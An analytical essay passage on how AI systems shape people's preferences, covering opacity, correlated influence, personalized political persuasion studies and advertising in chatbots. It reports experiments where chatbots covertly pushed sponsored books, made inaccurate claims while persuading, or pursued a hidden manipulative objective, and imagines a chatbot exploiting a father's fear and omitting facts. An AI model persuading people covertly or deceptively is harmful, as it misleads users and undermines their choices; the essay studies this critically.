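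A standard formula in statistics shows how quickly a shared influence uses up the benefit of numbers. Suppose n people each estimate how much good the charge would do. Their estimates are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, so that r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

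n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A thousand people count as a thousand independent ones if r is 0, but as only about 20 if r is 0.05, and at that value a million people also count as about 20. Real opinions are messier than this, and people also share errors for reasons unrelated to AI. But the formula shows that a source can make a large majority much less informative than it looks without dominating everyone's thinking.

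The same is true of tastes. If people who get their music from many different sources come to love the same album, a stranger has some reason to think it is worth hearing. He has less reason if one feed kept playing it to all of them. Each listener's enjoyment is still good evidence of what to buy her as a gift. Each person's vote also still counts once, because people vote partly to settle what to do, whether or not the majority is right. Correlation weakens the inference from "many people want this" to "this is good", but it doesn't weaken each person's claim to have her preference respected.

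Ordinary institutions also cause correlated errors. A country with one television channel gave everyone the same evening news, and a national curriculum teaches every child the same version of history. A personalized feed might cause fewer correlated errors, since it can push different people in different directions. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions seems more likely to push them in the same direction, although X's algorithm shows that a feed can do this too.

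An AI system's influence is harder to measure when almost everyone uses it. A hymn singer with neighbors who never went to church could see what people like her came to love without it. If nearly everyone in a city uses the same chatbot, few people remain whose preferences could show what the others would have wanted without it.

### Not knowing, and not being able to find out

To isolate opacity, suppose a friend had lent the listener the same ambient albums in the order her feed played them. She could have asked him why he picked each one, but she can't ask her feed. Critics often say this opacity sets AI influence apart, but "opaque" can mean that a person doesn't know she is being influenced, doesn't know how, or has no way to find out.

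*Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) describes a case in which people don't know that anyone is trying to influence them. When Garmin Connect, a fitness app, detects that a user has walked less than usual, it offers her a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the ten is an advertisement for a $40 sleep program. A user who takes the list for health advice doesn't realize that it is partly a sales pitch.

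Susser thinks habit makes this kind of ignorance common. In an example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it fails. Similarly, a woman who is used to her phone attends to her messages rather than the phone itself. Publishing a ranking formula would not change this, because someone who has been scrolling for an hour isn't thinking about the formula.

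People can also know that something influences them without knowing how. Susser quotes a study of Uber, whose app showed drivers a map that colored areas of high demand and gave the exact extra pay available in each. In October 2015, the company kept the colors but removed the figures. Drivers could still tell the map was meant to draw them toward busy areas, but those who had learned to head for the red areas when it showed the pay could no longer see how much extra they would earn there.

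People's inability to find out how they are being influenced is a more lasting problem. Susser imagines a cafeteria that arranges its food differently for each customer. In an ordinary cafeteria, anyone can see that the salad is at eye level and the cake is on the bottom shelf, and can ask the manager about it. In Susser's cafeteria, customers who compared notes would learn that they had seen different counters, but not why. The 2022 critique of automated influence similarly criticizes companies that know how well their influence works and don't tell anyone. It compares them to a firm that alone can test the water for a contaminant and keeps the results to itself.

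Parents' influence is opaque in all of these ways. The hymn singer didn't know at four that anyone was shaping her tastes, and at fifty she has only a rough idea of how they did it. She can't ask her parents if they are dead, and if they are alive they may not remember or may never have known.

An AI system can be easier to investigate than a parent. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, change one instruction, and repeat the test, but nobody can raise the hymn singer again without the hymns to compare the results. Yang and colleagues could compare copies of a model from before and after a stage of training, and X's users could switch to a chronological feed and see what changed. Engineers can also change a ranking weight quickly, whereas a mother who learns that she has been praising the wrong things may find it hard to stop.

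But most of the people who can do this are employed by the companies. Outsiders can test a chatbot, but they can't see what a private feed showed a particular user, or what it would have shown her under different settings. A parent's influence is opaque mainly because memory and self-knowledge are limited, while a feed's is opaque partly because the system is complex and partly because a company has decided not to let people look. That decision may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets or other users' privacy. If it isn't, users have a complaint against the company that they don't have against their parents, and legislators can do something about it.

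Opacity prevents people from settling their doubts about a preference, but it doesn't by itself make the preference a worse guide to their good. Opacity matters less when people can check the facts themselves, as the voter can. The companion user has no similar fact to look up, so not knowing how her app works leaves more of her question unanswered.

Learning about an influence also doesn't always remove it. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry and believes the algorithm favors posts like theirs. She still resents the left more after browsing. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings made no noticeable difference either. Disclosure may give Marianne reason to distrust her resentment without reducing it.

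### Where each difference matters

The comparisons give different answers depending on whether we are judging a preference, an influencer or a policy.

| Feature | Authority of the preference | Wrongness of the influence | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization pressure | Makes it weaker evidence of the person's good if the target differs from that good | Can be wrong without intent if the risk was predictable and avoidable | Limits on what systems optimize for |
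| Reach over many people | No direct effect | May add little to each person's complaint | Main concern, because it gives a few people power over many |
| Correlated influence | Little effect on one person's preference, but weakens agreement as evidence | Little by itself | A reason to want several independent systems |
| Not knowing that or how one is influenced | Leaves its history untested | Worse if someone hides the influence | Disclosure, though this may not reduce the effect |
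| Being unable to find out | Leaves doubts unresolved | Wrong if a company withholds answers without good reason | Access for independent researchers |

Changing one feature at a time hides what the features do together. If Brandon started sending his invitations only when Alice was unhappy, she would probably notice after a while, or another friend would point it out. She could then be more careful about accepting them. A feed can follow the same pattern for years without her noticing, because she can't see what determines its timing.

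Scale can remove another safeguard, which is disagreement from people who have been influenced differently. A mother with strange ideas about what deserves praise affects her own children, but they also have teachers, friends and grandparents with other ideas. A misleading change to a popular chatbot could reach all of these people. The parity argument is weakest here because, although ordinary influence is often as strong as AI influence and as hard to see, people under it usually meet others who will argue with them. The voter would have better grounds for his opinion if he discussed the road charge with someone who had never asked the chatbot about it.

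## Persuasion tailored to the individual

A chatbot that persuades a city to accept a road charge can use different arguments on different people. It could talk to a father about children's lungs and to a shopkeeper about delivery times. Personalization means using data about an individual to fit content or arguments to that person. Many people find it sinister, yet doctors and teachers routinely adjust what they say to the person in front of them. So either personalization itself undermines autonomy, which would mean that doctors and teachers undermine it too, or only some uses of it do.

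### Four ways to fit a message to a person

Suppose the voter is an accountant with an asthmatic daughter, and he thinks people should pay for the damage they cause. A chatbot that knew this could choose a topic to suit him by bringing up air quality near schools when he hadn't asked about it. It could tailor an explanation to what he knows by laying out the charge's costs and revenue like a set of accounts. It could appeal to his values by pointing out that drivers don't pay for the harm their exhaust does. Or it could target a weakness by waiting until the night after his daughter's worst attack to tell him she may not survive another winter without the charge.

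A good statistics teacher also chooses topics, explanations and appeals to suit her students. She uses league tables to teach a boy who loves football. She skips fractions because he already knows them, and because he hates cheats, she shows him how statistics can expose match-fixing. We don't think this makes his interest in statistics any less his own, but we would if she had noticed that he was lonely and falsely told him that all the popular children take her course.

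Both the talk about school air and the midnight warning appeal to the voter's love for his daughter, so the line between a value and a weakness must depend on how the message works rather than on which fact about him the chatbot uses. An argument about exhaust near schools should seem as good to him at breakfast as it did the night before, but the midnight warning works best while he is too frightened to ask how much difference the charge would make. Fear isn't always a weakness, though. If the air really is dangerous for his daughter, a doctor who frightens him by saying so is helping him.

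Slides from a 2025 talk by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, published by the Dutch research institute CWI, include two real examples. Facebook had technology that could identify moments when young people felt "worthless" or "insecure" and needed a confidence boost. The company did not dispute this. In the second example, "alternative" cancer clinics bought advertisements that appeared when people searched Google for the names of leading cancer centers. The clinics only matched advertisements to a topic, as a shop does when it advertises boots to people searching for boots, but many of the people searching were ill and frightened, and the clinics were offering them pseudoscience.

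### From psychological targeting to chatbots

Much of the worry about personalized persuasion goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how the firm's chief executive advertised its success at swaying voters by inferring their psychological vulnerabilities from their online behavior. His claims were a sales pitch, so they are poor evidence that the method worked.

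Matz and colleagues provided better evidence in 2017. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, they predicted Facebook users' personalities and showed them advertisements written to match, which affected what people bought. The three studies included more than 3.5 million people in total, according to Scientific American. The researchers focused on extraversion and openness to experience, and did not claim that targeting would work on everyone. Because they recorded real purchases, the studies are good evidence that tailoring can have some effect on average, but they are less informative about whether it can change someone's mind about a policy.

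Language models then made it easy to write a different message for each person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones. But when Hackenburg and Margetts had a language model tailor political messages to people's demographic attributes, the tailoring did not make the messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and that others might well find an advantage.

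Knowing more about someone doesn't always make them easier to persuade. MIT Sloan describes a study of political advertising in which targeted advertisements did better than the alternatives, but targeting voters by several characteristics worked no better than targeting them by one. Stafford writes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the difference between two advertisements is typically far larger than the difference between personalized and unpersonalized versions of the same advertisement.

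### Debates with and without personal data

These messages were all one-way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 short online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

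When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterward were 81% higher than in debates between two people where the opponent had no such data. When GPT-4 lacked the data, the odds were 22% higher than in those human debates, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human opponents got no detectable benefit from the data, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to work out how to use it.

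The experiment was too small to show whether personal data made GPT-4 much more persuasive or no more persuasive at all, although these results seem to show that it helped and the paper originally said so. Testing that claim requires comparing GPT-4 with the data directly against GPT-4 without it, and *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in calculating this comparison. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

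### How much the personal data adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) give a clearer answer in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, typically for nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

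The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. They gave a model the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it. They trained models on earlier conversations that included such details, along with facts such as age and political party. They also used a second model, which had the same information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade her. The table compares the average gain from personalization with the gains from other changes.

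| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, for commercial chatbots | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, for open models | 2.32 |
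| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, and the personal data accounted for less than a twentieth of that shift. No form of personalization added more than a point in any of the experiments.

But the comparison leaves out some tailoring. Even a chatbot with no data about the voter can tailor its argument to what he types, for example by responding to his worry about the cost of driving to work. The 0.43 points are what a file on him adds to a conversation in which he is already revealing a good deal about himself. Some of the 2.94 points that conversation adds may come from this responsiveness, although conversations also have more room for arguments than a 200-word message.

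The researchers also tested one of the four kinds of tailoring almost by itself, by telling the model to connect its position with some participants' core moral values. This instruction and another, to draw out the person's views at length before arguing, both worked significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The best instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

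### Experts, speed and false claims

If the number of claims matters so much, an AI system should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

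The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also got more opponents to change sides, as the voter did. Among people who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them raised their average by only about a point, which could have been chance.

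The researchers then limited the AI to messages of roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced nearly 300 words almost at once. Under the new limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This doesn't prove that the claims were what persuaded people, since a large amount of text could persuade them in other ways. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as much as their ratings of how well they felt understood. If the AI's advantage had come from reading people's characters, we would expect the reverse.

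In a last experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. So the AI's advantage isn't confined to survey answers, though participants had only £1 at stake.

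In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

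Falsehoods do not appear to persuade better than truths, however. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that produces a great many claims apparently runs out of good ones. The 2026 experiments suggest that listeners do little to filter out the inaccurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who had heard more inaccurate ones were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

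### How long a changed opinion lasts

After one month, people who had talked to GPT-4o in the 2025 study still showed 36 to 42% of the original change. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 experiments on political opinions after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. The change in donations was also undetectable a few months later.

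How much the chatbot affects the voter's choice depends largely on when he votes. Most of its influence may remain if he votes a week after talking to it, but most will probably have faded after a year unless he keeps returning to the subject. He talked to it on several evenings, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make such a change last.

The fading doesn't show that his opinion was a bad one, since people forget good arguments too, and a lasting change wouldn't show that it was sound. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published experiments in which dialogues with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, with a follow-up at two months. These are among the most encouraging cases of AI persuasion because the change came through evidence. Someone who gives up a false theory after hearing what is wrong with it has improved his opinion by his own standards.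 Tailoring helps him do this, because if he says why he thinks the moon landing was faked, a good reply has to address that reason. But a later paper by Costello and colleagues reports that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. What looks like evidence can apparently move people in either direction, so we have to examine the evidence itself.

### What the voter doesn't know about the message

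One argument against tailored persuasion is that it depends on concealment. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it arguably manipulative to fit messages to people's personalities without their awareness or control. If a chatbot persuades a voter with arguments chosen to suit him, and he would have been unmoved had he known this, then the arguments worked partly because he didn't know.

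Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether tailored advertisements persuade people less when they are warned about the tailoring. Across three studies, 1,767 people with high or low scores for openness to experience each rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten of the advertisements suited the person's personality and five did not. Five of the ten suitable advertisements came with a popup warning that someone had probably tailored the text to appeal to that person.

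In the first study, the average persuasiveness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.47 for the unmatched advertisements, 2.68 for the matched ones, and 2.66 for the matched ones with a warning. The other two studies gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the warning made no practical difference. That is a little strong, because they counted any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and the advantage of tailoring was itself only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. By their own estimates, the warning removed between 12 and 37% of that advantage, so most of it remained. The ratings also measure only how persuasive people thought the advertisements were, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

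Disclosing how an advertiser got its information seems to matter more. The Intercept (2018) describes a Harvard Business School experiment in which people saw versions of an advertisement that differed only in the explanation of why they were seeing it. Advertisements lose some of their effect when people learn that the advertiser used information from outside the site, or inferred things they had never told it. Carrella's participants, by contrast, knew that the information came from surveys they had filled in, so people may mind how an advertiser found out about them more than the tailoring itself.

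Suppose the voter discovers that the chatbot learned about his daughter's asthma from a pharmacy's records, and is so angry that he stops supporting the road charge. His anger is justified, but it isn't evidence about the charge, which will have the same effect on air quality as if he had mentioned the asthma himself. Disclosure can therefore weaken a preference even when nothing was wrong with it.

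He would have a better reason to reconsider if the chatbot had hidden something about the charge. For example, a study might predict that drivers will avoid the charge by taking the road past his daughter's school, and the chatbot might leave it out because its profile of him suggests that this fact would turn him against the plan more than any other. Everything it told him would be true, but he would change his mind if he knew about the study. Personal data makes this kind of omission easier because it can show which fact to keep from which person. A teacher who picks football examples for a boy isn't doing this unless she also avoids examples that would show him where she is wrong.

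### Whether tailoring bypasses reason

Critics also say that tailored persuasion bypasses people's reasoning. The trials support this less than one might expect, since facts and evidence persuaded participants more than appeals to values did, and participants thought the arguments they heard were strong. The voter could give a mostly accurate account of what convinced him.

But he had little chance to check it, because thirty-seven claims in a conversation of typical length is about one every 23 seconds. He is reasoning, but from claims he has to take on trust, and their number alone may persuade him that the case must be good. This problem has almost nothing to do with tailoring, since he would also face it with a chatbot that knew nothing about him. He could escape it by looking up the two or three claims that matter most to him.

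The charge does fit the midnight warning about his daughter. Fear keeps him from asking the obvious questions, and the chatbot chose the moment for that reason. None of the trials tested anything like this. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect of personalization when they gave models people's opinions and background, in conversations those people had agreed to as part of a survey. This doesn't show that reaching someone when they are most frightened or lonely would also add only half a point.

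### Messages that nobody else sees

Carrella and colleagues raise an objection that concerns the public more than the individual. When only the sender and the recipient see a political message, opponents can't dispute it, and a party can promise different people incompatible things. The voter might hear that the revenue from the charge will pay for cleaner buses, while the shopkeeper hears that it will all go to cutting business taxes. Each promise sounds reasonable on its own, but somebody would notice the contradiction if both appeared on the same billboard.

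This affects how much the voter should trust what he hears. If a campaign prints a figure for hospital admissions on every bus and opponents who want to discredit it never do, that is some reason to believe the figure. If the figure has appeared only on his phone, their silence is no evidence that it is true, because they may never have seen it.

None of this requires personal data. A canvasser at the door can also make promises that nobody else hears, and a chatbot could privately give the voter a bad figure without knowing his name. The data adds a way to decide who gets which promise. Here too it would help the voter to talk to someone else, ideally an opponent of the charge who is eager to find a mistake in the figure.

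### What takes authority away from a tailored opinion

Suppose the chatbot had used the pharmacy's records only to choose which true and relevant facts to start with, and had also told him about the traffic past the school. The company would still have wronged him, as the father wronged the mathematician, but his opinion would be as well founded as if a friend who knew about the asthma had told him the same things.

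A false hospital figure weakens his opinion, whether or not anyone tailored the figure to him. Omitting the study weakens it in a similar way, because an opinion based on true statements can still depend on his not having heard the rest. In either case, once he learns the facts, he can see whether his other reasons are enough to support his opinion.

An appeal to his fear is harder to correct because it may contain no false statement. His friend would be right to give little weight to the preference he states on the night of the attack, and to ask him again in a week. If he then supports the charge for reasons he can give calmly, the way the chatbot got his attention no longer counts against his opinion, but it still does if he can't think about the charge without picturing his daughter in an ambulance.

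## Whether the influencer's commercial interest is a reason to discount the preference

The voter's friend would trust the chatbot's arguments less if its maker earned money from road charges. Many people would go further and say that any preference counts for less if whoever created it profits from it. Economists and philosophers debated this about advertising long before chatbots existed.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

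Economists usually defend producing more goods by saying that people want them. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, objects that in a rich society production itself creates many of those wants. It does so passively when a neighbor's new car makes a man want one, and actively through advertising. Galbraith concludes that wants created by production can't justify it. His objection doesn't depend on the wants being frivolous or immoral. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts every morning, he would have good reason to look for silk shirts. But if he had raised the demons himself, he might wonder whether to get rid of them instead of looking for more shirts.

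In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepts that production creates wants but denies that this makes them unimportant. He thinks only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn to want everything else from those around them. For example, nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote one. Schools employ writers to give pupils a taste for literature, and if a want were unimportant because its supplier had created it, that taste would be unimportant too.

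This refutes the general claim that created wants don't matter. It doesn't settle the case where one party deliberately creates a want and profits from satisfying it. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine what consumers want. He denies that any producer can, because rivals are trying to persuade the same people, and those people also copy each other. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* adds that General Motors, one of Galbraith's favorite examples of a firm that could dictate taste, had about half the US car market when he wrote about it in 1967 and less than half that share by 2005.

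Hayek's defense depends on rivals being able to make their own case. A shopper who asks a chatbot which car to buy hears about all the cars from the same source, so a manufacturer that paid to have the chatbot favor its cars could also influence how it described its rivals' cars.

Galbraith gives an example of one party creating a need and supplying the remedy. A humanitarian keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is filling them by knocking people down with his car. This doesn't show that created wants lack urgency. A woman with a broken leg needs a bed just as much if the doctor ran her over as if she fell off a ladder, but the doctor can't claim credit for treating her. Similarly, people may badly want a product that a company made them want, but the company can't cite their satisfaction as proof that it has improved their lives, since they might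 have been equally content with neither the want nor the product.

Galbraith would answer that a broken leg creates a real need, but a want that takes an expensive campaign to create can't be urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. But the effort it took to create a want is a poor guide to how much it matters later. Suppose a father pushes his daughter toward mathematics for years, and by thirty-five she would be lost without it.

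### Whether an advertiser's desire can be the customer's own

Philosophers disputed whether advertising undermines autonomy. *Advertising and behavior control* (Arrington, 1982) considers whether it gives people desires that aren't their own, makes their desires irrational, takes away their free choice or controls them. Arrington concludes that it does none of these things intrinsically or often. The endorsement test supports him on whether the desires are people's own, because a man who wants a raincoat after seeing an advertisement can be happy to want it.

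Crisp replied in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987) that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason. He argued that it also causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision, which autonomy requires. His example is a cinema that flashes ice-cream advertisements.

Crisp seems right about the cinema and Arrington about the raincoat, but money makes no difference in either case. If a health charity flashed pictures of broccoli during the film, the audience would be just as unable to decide whether to let the pictures affect them. And the man's wish to stay dry is still his own even though a shop made £20 from it. If commercial interest is a reason to discount a preference, it must be for a reason other than the method of persuasion.

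Two reasons for discounting the preference are more plausible. The first, the trust discount, is that a seller's interest makes its advice less trustworthy, which weakens any belief based on that advice. The second, the selection discount, is that the seller's interest explains why someone came to have this want and not another, which critics often take as a reason to give the want itself less weight.

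### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, the first ads appeared below answers with a "sponsored" label, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said it would not show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In 2025 he said that letting companies pay for a higher place in the chatbot's recommendations would be "catastrophic".

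The business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that the business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By late October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and ran advertisements in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, although The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* says 83 countries. Other companies also sell space around AI answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google can place advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results.

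OpenAI says that advertisers can't affect ChatGPT's answers. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI's engineers describe a separate model that selects advertisements first by their likely usefulness to the user and only then by their value to the advertiser. It can select advertisements for people who haven't said they want to buy anything, so someone who asks how to format a résumé might see one for a graphic design platform. This is a mild and possibly helpful kind of want creation in Galbraith's sense.

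Newer products tie selling more closely to conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an advertisement chat with an agent the advertiser sponsors. OpenAI's assistant dots makes unprompted suggestions and can buy things. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company wants to get the unsponsored version right before considering advertisements there.

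### When the chatbot itself does the selling

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what would happen if companies stopped separating answers from advertising. The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose one book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" without telling participants. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

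| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

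Random choice would have produced about 20%, so listing the books first had little effect and persuasion had a large one. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could have been due to chance. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive but unlabeled chatbot noticed any bias.

The chatbots wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, which they tended to describe flatly or with caveats. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives in these ways. The researchers didn't control which techniques the chatbots used, so this doesn't prove that these descriptions caused the choices. But it is what we would expect if Hayek's protection had failed, since no rival was there to promote the other books.

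People also missed advertising in an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), in which a chatbot worked product placements into its answers. About 49% of the participants who saw an advertising disclosure still noticed no advertisements. Without the disclosure, participants found the answers with advertising more credible and helpful than the control chatbot's.

These experiments show what chatbots can do when instructed to sell, but not that ChatGPT does it. ChatGPT's advertisements appear below its answers, which is closer to the second row of the table, where the effect was small. A sponsored agent has more reason to persuade, but a user who reached it by clicking on an advertisement probably knows that it represents the advertiser.

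### How much to trust an adviser with a commission

Suppose the listener is deciding between two pairs of headphones, and each is equally likely to suit her better. An honest assistant picks the better pair 80% of the time, so she can be 80% confident in its recommendation. Another assistant's maker earns a commission on one pair. The assistant recommends that pair 90% of the time when it is the better one and 60% of the time when it is worse. If it recommends the pair that pays, the chance that the pair is better is:

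0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If it recommends the pair that doesn't pay, the chance is 80%, the same as with the honest assistant. If it always recommended the pair that pays, the chance would be 50%, as if she had never asked.

Learning about the commission never makes her less than 50% confident that the headphones are good, because the commission isn't evidence that they are bad. The trust discount therefore removes support from a belief without supporting the opposite belief. The discount also stops mattering once she has better evidence. After wearing the headphones for a month, she knows whether they suit her, whoever recommended them. The voter could likewise get better evidence by checking the hospital figure, even if a toll operator had sponsored the chatbot.

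In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models put a company's interests ahead of the user's, for example when a sponsored product costs more than an otherwise equal one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and reports that users can easily defend themselves by asking the chatbot for a table, where a higher price is harder to hide.

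An adviser without a sponsor can still deserve limited trust. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference for a product in 79% of the answers that recommended one, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. Yet asking again could produce a different recommendation. A shopper may give "I'd buy this one" as much weight from a chatbot as from a friend, who has usually settled on that choice.

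People seem to trust a chatbot less when they learn that it carries advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a preprint by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advertisement reduced trust by making the AI system seem less neutral. But lower trust doesn't reliably weaken the effect of a chatbot's advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was sycophantic slightly reduced their trust in it but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Many people apparently take a chatbot's bias into account when they judge the chatbot but not when they decide what they want.

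### Why the seller cultivated this want

A commercial interest can be a reason to distrust an influencer's advice, but not every preference rests on advice. Suppose a music service pays lower royalties on ambient music than on guitar bands, and adds ambient music to a listener's feed for that reason. Nobody tells her the music is good. She hears it and comes to love it. The royalties explain why she loves ambient music rather than flamenco, but her grandmother's record collection could have shaped her taste in the same way, and nobody would discount her taste for that reason. Discounting her preference because a commercial motive determined what she heard therefore requires a further premise that connects the motive to a fault in the preference.

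One candidate is that the want would fade if she learned where it came from. This is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence, and the book experiment tested something like it. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39% in each condition kept the book, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more willing to give it up than anyone else. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the three groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept their book still did.

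Even this small drop may overstate how many people realized they had never really wanted the book. The researchers interpret it as a reaction against manipulation, and someone can give up a good book because she resents how she came to choose it. On the other hand, most participants had taken the dollar the first time, so their wants were weak, and nobody had a month to grow attached to a book. The experiment does show that some commercially created wants persist after disclosure.

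What people learn about the source also matters. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation and explained what hidden incentives the tactics might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than other participants' beliefs did. From a "Sponsored" label, readers learn only that someone has paid, and they have to work out for themselves what the chatbot is doing as a result. But the interface intervened while people were still making up their minds, so the study is better evidence that an explanation can keep a belief from forming than that it can remove a desire someone already has.

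If a person stops wanting something after learning where the want came from, there is no preference left to discount. The possibility that this will happen is mainly a reason to tell people where a want came from and then ask them again.

### Where the seller's interest and the user's come apart

A better reason to discount the preference may be that it serves the seller at the user's expense. Suppose a company could interest a man in any one of ten hobbies, and a year later he would be glad to have taken up four of them. The company picks the hobby that earns it the most. If earnings are unrelated to whether he will be glad, his chance of being glad is 40%, the same as with a random suggestion. The chance might be 10% if the company earns most from equipment that people buy and leave in the garage, or 70% if it earns most from subscriptions that only contented people renew.

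The company chose by profit in all three cases, so the profit motive can't explain why the second is worse. The size of the gap between the target and the person's good is what matters, as it was with the feed that advertised to Alice. That gap can be small, as in the book experiment. The researchers took the catalog from readers' lists of the best books of two decades and picked the sponsored ones at random, so a participant steered to one probably still got a decent book. At the other extreme is a sponsored product that costs more than an equally good rival, because almost everything the seller gains is money the buyer loses.

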